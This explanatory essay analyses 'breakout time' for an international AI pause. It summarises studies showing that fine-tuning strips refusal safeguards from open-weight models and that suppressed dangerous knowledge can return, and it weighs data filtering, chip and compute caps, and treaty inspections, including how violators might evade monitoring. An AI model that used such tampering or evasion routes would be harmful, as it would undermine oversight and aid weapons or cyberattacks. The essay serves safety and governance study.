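Breakout time is shortest when a downloaded model already has the dangerous ability and its only safeguard is its training to refuse. An attacker then needs only enough time to undo that training.

Removing a safeguard by fine-tuning usually does not take long. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 attempts for each combination. They counted only attempts that left the model with at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Tampering undid every model's refusals and left its other abilities largely intact.

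Most of the defences against tampering tested in the study failed. One helped a little, but the model scored only about 18% on the general test with it, compared with 45% without it. Nearly all the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, though two larger ones were about as vulnerable. The study did not cover models that lack the dangerous knowledge in the first place.

### Hidden and absent abilities

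A model that refuses to explain something can still have the explanation in its weights, and a little fine-tuning can get the model to give it. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable training data as well as chips.

It isn't always obvious whether a safeguard has removed dangerous knowledge or only hidden it. Some developers try to scramble this knowledge after training, so that the model answers wrongly instead of refusing. *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that such a model soon began answering questions about dangerous biology again after further training on text unrelated to biology. The new text couldn't have taught it the answers, so the knowledge must still have been there. Models that had never seen the dangerous material didn't improve.

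*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, warns that a company adapting a model to its own work may unintentionally revive behaviour that the developer had suppressed.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by fine-tuning it for biology and hacking. They then compared it with other models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

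They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours. That is enough to run 1,000 chips for three weeks, or to run the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside a monitored site for about three and a half years.

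Fine-tuning removed almost all of the model's refusals and left its general ability intact. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it answered questions it had previously refused. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it declined every question, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts. The refusals had hidden most of that ability, though the training also added some new skill. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

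Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so the training had no hidden ability to uncover. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches.

The fine-tuned model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on almost every test. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the "High" level of risk in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

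Wallace and colleagues note that they did not restore some hazardous biology they had filtered out of the original training data, that their fine-tuning data was fairly small, and that most of their tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They also left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far below the High level in that area. The study therefore provides some evidence about help with a weapon but none about automated AI research.

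The finding also concerns a model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach the High level. A similar test could well go differently today, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported running such tests before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such tests a necessary step.

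### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtering training data could keep models from learning a dangerous ability. It compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on ordinary text with others trained on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse than the others on multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but relevant to weapons, and about as well on unrelated subjects.

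The team then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps, each a small update to the weights. The models remained resistant throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after training typically fail within a few hundred steps.

However, filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance by a search tool. A person with the same search tool could read that information themselves, so the model would add little unless it could also interpret or combine the results.

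The study tested recall of facts in fairly weak models, none of which could carry out a research project. Its authors also think that stronger attacks probably exist. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) retested the same models in October and found that the filtered model's apparent advantage could vanish or reverse.

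Rosati and colleagues stopped their retest after 293 steps, so it is unclear how the models would compare over 10,000. But they also prove that the absence of information from a model cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. For example, a model that has read nothing about dangerous viruses may have learned enough ordinary biology to pick up the rest quickly.

Lightly filtering training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction, and found no clear loss of biological ability.

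More precise filters may work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford remove individual word fragments instead of whole documents, and find that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. They caution that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful in the user's question.

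Filtering also has to happen before or during training, so it can't help with a model whose weights are already public.

### A skill that overlaps with programming

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, allows a rare comparison of filtered and unfiltered training in a large commercial model. Maier reports that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot increased its post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward.

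Moonshot removed the security material from both but kept ordinary programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It then gave the model three attempts at each of a set of tasks that involved exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores from Moonshot's own test:

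| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The version trained with the security data gained 57.2 points over K3. Removing that data reduced the gain by about a sixth, to 47.7 points.

This is probably because hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it fails, run tools and keep trying when something doesn't work, and a programmer needs the same skills to repair the flaw. The gpt-oss tests support this explanation, since that model failed at hacking mostly because it was a poor agent in general. A developer could filter more aggressively, but would eventually have to remove the programming data that makes the model worth using.

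Dangerous biology is probably easier to filter because more of it consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering may work for this kind of knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. But dangerous biology also depends on general scientific skills, such as planning an experiment and interpreting its result, and a filter that removes facts about pathogens would leave most of these skills in place.

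K3.1 Pro is also a limited test of filtering. Moonshot built it on K3, so the filtering presumably left in place what K3 had already learned. A model filtered from the start of training might have lost more.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, so the release didn't raise the best open score, at least compared with that model. But the cuts probably didn't lengthen anyone's breakout time, because an attacker who wanted the higher-scoring model could use DeepSeek's. K3.1 Pro's scores before and after the cuts show how much skill the released version lost, but not how long someone would need to restore it.

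### Time, money and expertise

Many studies measure a safeguard's resistance in fine-tuning steps, which are a poor guide to breakout time. The 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly 0.2% of the chip time used to train the model. The paper acknowledges that anyone who could run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

They think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The biology text they used came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They suggest that data for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help.

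In the formula for breakout time, collecting that data counts as preparation. If specialists need three months to collect it and the fine-tuning then takes 17 hours, ten times as many chips would save less than a day. Limits on chips would therefore barely hinder this attack, but a shortage of willing specialists might stop it.

The breakout time for a given safeguard can vary widely between actors. A state with its own virologists could assemble the fine-tuning data, but a novice probably could not. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their own biology datasets took more expertise to build than a novice would be likely to have. Filtering is therefore most useful against novices, who would also gain the most from the model's help, since experts who can replace the missing data need the model less.

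That protection lasts only until a capable group shares its work. Many open models already have public "uncensored" versions, whose makers have removed the refusals. If somebody undid a filtered model's safeguards and posted the result, everyone else's breakout time would fall to the time it takes to download it. A developer should therefore estimate how much work this would take the most capable attacker who might publish the modified weights, even if the people it worries about are much less skilled.

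How well a defence appears to resist fine-tuning also depends on who tests it. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When outsiders tested the best defences, those defences lasted only several hundred steps.

Some newer papers measure how much compute recovery takes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) trains models of several sizes on data with different levels of filtering, then measures the compute needed to restore the lost ability. It is the first test of how well filtering holds up in models that work with proteins instead of ordinary text. *DETER* (2026) uses a similar measure to test an alternative to filtering, in which the developer trains with the dangerous material to make the model harder to fine-tune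 on that subject later. Compute is a better measure than steps, but it leaves out the data and people needed.

### Laboratory scores and real-world harm

Breakout time ends when a model gives useful help, and a test score can't show exactly when that happens. K3 solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test. But *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that in some tests by the security company Irregular, K3 showed relevant skill at researching software flaws but did not achieve a confirmed breach.

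A high score is probably weaker evidence of real harm in biology. A multiple-choice test measures what a model can recall. Someone trying to make a weapon would also need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and would have to notice when the model was wrong.

A score can also understate the danger, because a real attacker may make more attempts than the tester did. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve three-quarters of a set of professional hacking challenges. An attacker searching public source code for flaws on private machines might be able to make that many. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

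## Designing a pause around a target breakout time

Someone who breaks a pause could start from published weights, known methods and whatever chips they can get. A September 2026 proposal, modelled on the Iran deal, would therefore have governments set the limit of a pause by how long it would take to build a dangerous system from that starting point. They would permit only models from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to build either AI that can improve itself without human help or AI that can help people carry out a biological attack.

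### Stopping well short of the danger

Pausing at a harmless model can still leave too short a breakout time. Current models already help researchers build their successors, so the last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous system should take less time than the fifth before it. A model 80% of the way to a dangerous system might be safe to use but leave so little work that a violator could finish before anyone noticed.

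The proposal sets a target breakout time of two to three years because the estimate could be badly wrong. If the true breakout time is a third of the estimate, a three-year target still leaves governments a year to react, while a one-year target leaves them four months. By that reasoning, two years is too low a target, since the same error would leave only eight months. An error of that size is quite possible, given how widely estimates of algorithmic progress vary.

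Governments could permit stronger models if they allowed fewer chips. In the proposal's example, a pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and a certain number of chips per owner might give the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model, Claude Fable 5.0, and twice as many chips. The proposal doesn't calculate this, but Gan's equation for research speed can illustrate the tradeoff. On Gan's scale, automated machine learning engineering is 0% and top-expert AI is 100%. The table shows how far along this scale the strongest permitted model could be, if the violator starts from that model and adds no chips.

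| Violator's compute, as a share of the leading developer's | For a breakout time of one year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 35% | 11% | below 0% |
| A quarter | 57% | 35% | 21% |
| A tenth | 68% | 50% | 37% |
| A hundredth | 87% | 77% | 69% |

If the violator has as much compute as the leading developer, a three-year target rules out even a model that automates machine learning engineering. The percentages depend on Gan's illustrative 18 months for the whole journey. Reducing the violator's chips is an inefficient way to lengthen the breakout time, because under this equation, doubling the time from a given model means cutting those chips by three quarters.

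### Lowering the limit later

The proposal would let officials tighten the limits during the pause. Suppose the strongest permitted model is Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and somebody leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient. Officials should then consider ordering that Model 8 be deleted and making Model 7 the new limit. The proposal presents this as a toy example, because efficiency and capability are different things.

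The adjustment also works only if leaks are rare. If methods kept improving threefold a year, they would improve by 20% every two months, or every month at tenfold a year. No authority could delete a model that often, so the adjustment depends on a ban that stops most research into better methods.

Officials could not withdraw an open model that exceeded the limit, so they would reduce the number of chips each owner may hold, perhaps drastically. In the table, a violator with as much compute as the leading developer needs two years to break out if it starts from a model at 11%. If somebody published a model at 50%, governments would have to cut that violator's compute to a tenth to restore the two years.

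### Other places to stop

A freeze at the present frontier is simpler. Each company could stop at its current level, or those behind could catch up with the leader and then stop. No company would have to give up a model, but the breakout time would be whatever it was on the day of the freeze. According to the September proposal, the leading companies are only one to two years from AI that can improve itself, so a freeze would probably miss even the lower target.

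A limit on dangerous capability would address the danger more directly than a limit on training compute. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, and inspectors can check it from outside.

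For this reason, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer a cap on compute. They accept that better methods would soon make any fixed cap too high, so they want an expert panel to revise it. The panel would lower the cap when a new model used less compute to match an older one's results on a broad set of tests. They would add a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

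An adjustable cap of this kind would hold capability roughly steady, but breakout time would still shrink as the stock of chips grew. The panel would have no reason to act, because no model would have improved. A target breakout time would require the panel to respond to the extra chips as well.

Another design stops the production of AI chips without restricting models. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider this unusually easy to verify because rival states can check for themselves whether a few dozen highly advanced factories are running. They think it might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research, but only if governments acted soon enough.

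A pause built around a target breakout time would still need caps on chips and compute as its enforceable rules, because inspectors can count chips and estimate the size of a training run but cannot check a breakout time directly. Officials would use the target to choose those caps and decide when to change them.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed set of such rules. It sets these limits:

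- Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who see the training code and data first.
- Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
- Further training of models that predate the agreement may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.
- Any group of more than 16 H100e must be in a declared and monitored facility.

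The draft limits further training because 50 to 100 models, many with open weights, had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Governments could not stop people from using these models, but they could try to stop large modifications. Unlike the September proposal, the draft does not require anyone to delete a model.

These limits are far below the existing legal thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's law on frontier models. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. MIRI admits that even a limit of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, and recommends braking early.

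The training limits and the chip limit are meant to work together. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100e deliver about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP a day, so they would need just under five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give two years because they assume 50% utilisation and the faster 8-bit number format. Their treaty would count 8-bit operations in full, so a violator could pass the limit in two years.

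| Limit | 16 H100e, 16-bit format, 40% utilisation | 16 H100e, 8-bit format, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |

One small, unmonitored cluster is a poor way to break the main training limit, because the owner would have to keep a single run going for years and somebody might notice.

Sixteen chips would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a dangerous system might need less computation than that or far more. A violator could also start from an open model, in which case the relevant limit is 10^23 FLOP, and the same chips would pass it in six months or less. Ten such clusters linked together would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months. The draft forbids linking clusters this way, but MIRI concedes that governments probably could not reliably monitor groups as small as 16 chips.

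Better training methods would also shorten the five years. If they became three times as efficient each year despite the research ban, the owner of 16 chips would finish soonest by waiting about a year and a half and then training for eleven months. After two and a half years in total, the model would match what 10^24 FLOP can produce today.

Above all, the calculation leaves out a government that breaks the agreement openly. A monitored site with 100,000 H100e could pass the limit within hours of its owner expelling the inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that breakout time may be too short while AI chips exist. Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them might lengthen it to a decade or more, but they doubt this is worth the loss of useful AI services. They rely instead on inspectors to detect a violation and on governments to stop it, by force if necessary.

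Two of their rules directly address breakout time. The United States and China, which would run the agreement together, could cap yearly chip production so that no country could stockpile chips to use after leaving. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, within that time, hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Without such a rule, a government could get a head start just by following the exit procedure. North Korea, for example, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb.

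### What the extra time costs

Governments have several ways to lengthen breakout time, and the costs differ greatly.

| Measure | Whom it slows most | Main cost | How easily governments could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop making AI chips | Anyone who needs more computing power later | Lost services and chip sales | Fairly easily, if the factories survive |
| Dismantle chips and their supply chain | Everyone | Most large-scale use of AI | Over a decade or more |
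| Supervise data centres | Secret projects | Inspectors, refits and lost secrecy | Quickly |
| Delete weights | Thieves, and followers who learn from the strongest models | The best current products | Only by training again |
| Restrict research | Anyone waiting for better methods | Scientific freedom | Quickly, but leaked methods stay public |

Reducing the number of chips works against every large project, whatever model it starts from. It is also more practical than controlling centrifuge parts, which firms in several countries can make, because only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. ASML sells about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. However, stopping production would not remove existing chips, and China is developing its own supply chain.

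*Supervised sites.* Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology for Plan A's data centres would take one to two years to prepare. Until chips can report securely on their own use, Scher and colleagues propose keeping inspectors permanently on site and slowing the connections between groups of chips, which hampers training much more than running finished models. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

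Supervision makes cheating easier to detect, but adds little to the time needed by a country that breaks the pause openly. A government that can restart its chips quickly when the pause ends can also restart them quickly to break it, unless the restart needs a rival's consent, as with chips that stop working without the other country's approval. Measures that are slow to undo give better protection, but their slowness also makes them hard to accept. Barnett and colleagues want any halt to be reversible once AI is safe, so negotiators have to decide how much protection to give up for reversibility.

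The September proposal favours deleting the weights of at least GPT-6, Anthropic's Mythos and Claude Fable 5.1, but calls this a gut instinct. Everyone would then have to fall back on the best open model, and no one could distil the deleted models any further.

But a company that still had its data, code and chips could repeat the training run. If it had a million H100e and the model took 10^27 FLOP to train, deleting the model would alone add only about a month to the company's breakout time, though it would also prevent the model from being stolen. Deletion lengthens breakout time substantially only if governments also restrict the company's chips.

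Inspectors would also struggle to confirm the deletion. In nuclear disarmament, they can watch workers cut up a missile and count the remaining missiles, but a company could delete a model in front of them and keep a copy on a portable drive. The proposal includes no way to find that copy. Governments could keep a sealed copy under joint control to allow them to reverse the decision, but someone might steal or seize it.

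*Research limits.* Limits on research keep the other limits from going out of date, and a government can repeal them in a day. Their legality is uncertain in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, notes that courts have never decided whether this is constitutional. Scher also considers checking that other countries obey a research ban a weak point in the plan. Governments could make compliance easier by paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet nuclear scientists.

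### Who would make the estimate

The September proposal leaves the limits to an unspecified authority. MIRI's draft would create a technical body with a director appointed jointly by the United States and China. In an emergency, the director could lower a compute limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Either government could therefore restore the old limit by withholding approval. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the whole agreement would be reviewed every three years, which is as long as the September proposal's target breakout time.

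Negotiators could set the limits on chips and training compute to fall on a fixed schedule unless both governments agree that the breakout time is still long enough. A government that wanted to keep a higher limit would then have to persuade its rival, and a deadlock would make the pause stricter instead of looser.

The estimators would depend on AI companies for much of their evidence, because the companies know best how fast their own research moves. A company that wants to keep a strong model has a reason to say the remaining work to reach dangerous AI would take years. A government might exaggerate in either direction, depending on whether a lower limit would hurt it more than its rival. It would help to have two independent teams make estimates from the same data, and the authority could act on the shorter one.

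### Checking the estimate by trial

Governments could test part of the estimate by paying a team to act as the violator. The team would spend a few months in a secure facility trying to reach a milestone well short of the endpoint. It would have the strongest permitted model and as many chips as a violator could plausibly gather. OpenAI ran a small trial of this kind before releasing gpt-oss, when it fine-tuned the model for biology and hacking. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a milder check, in which the technical body tests newly trained models to see what a given amount of compute can now achieve.

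A trial suits the biological endpoint fairly well, because fine-tuning takes days or weeks and researchers can measure the result with harmless substitute tasks. For self-improving AI, a trial can cover only the beginning. If the true breakout time is two years and progress accelerates as in Gan's equation, the team would have covered only about 6% of the distance after three months, an eighth of the time. Officials would have to measure that small advance accurately and then guess how long the rest would take.

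The team could not be allowed to finish. Even a partial trial would produce forbidden methods and people who knew how to use them, so the authority would have to guard both. A trial is more likely to reveal that an estimate is too long than that it is too short. If the team takes three months to reach a milestone that officials expected to take a year, the officials know the limit is too high. Failure is weaker evidence that the estimate is too short, because a better team might have succeeded.

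### Whether governments would lower a limit

Governments have sometimes agreed to limits below what they already had. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and to the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union each to retire more than four thousand warheads. In both cases, each side knew what it was giving up when it signed, whereas under a breakout target, governments would have to accept later cuts whose size nobody can predict.

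The precedents for that are weaker. Governments have never formally amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the limits in the 2015 Iran deal were due to loosen with time. The reductions would also be unfair to countries that had kept the rules. If someone outside the agreement published a strong open model, those countries would have to switch off chips, and a hostile state might publish one for that purpose.

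In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to Plan A on the grounds that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and relative power change. The objection also applies to an adjustable limit, since each adjustment would give governments a new occasion to reconsider whether to accept it.

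Supporters could reply that a fixed limit does not avoid the problem. If methods and chips keep improving, a government that refuses to lower the limit accepts a shorter breakout time, and an estimate at least makes that choice visible. Supporters could also ask for a low limit at the start, so that later cuts would be smaller and less frequent. A low initial limit would be harder to negotiate but easier to maintain, and is probably the better option.

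### Whether two years is still possible

Even if every company deleted its closed models, a violator could start from the best open one. The September proposal puts open models six to eight months behind the leading closed models, and the leading models one to two years from self-improving AI. The best open model would therefore be 18 to 32 months from self-improving AI at the frontier companies' pace. Two years is near the middle of that range, and three years is above it.

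Under Gan's equation, a violator with a quarter of a frontier company's compute would take twice as long, between three and a little over five years. The target therefore looks reachable for this endpoint if governments severely reduce the number of chips or keep violators away from most of them. Deleting weights would not be enough. A large country that took over its own supervised data centres would have far more than a quarter of the compute, so governments would have to shrink the existing stock of chips to meet the target against such a violator.

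Those figures also go out of date each time a stronger open model is released. A pause agreed after another year of progress in open models might start with a breakout time of less than two years, even under the most optimistic of these assumptions.

A two-year breakout time may already be unachievable for help with a biological weapon. MIRI noted in 2025 that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. If an open model can give that help once someone strips its safeguards, limiting future training or reducing the number of chips will not bring the breakout time back to two years.

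The proposal sets one target for both dangers, so the target becomes impossible to meet as soon as either danger is close. Governments could instead set a target of two or three years for self-improving AI and treat weapons separately. For weapons, they would test each model before its weights became public and focus their remaining efforts on the materials and laboratory work an attacker would still need.
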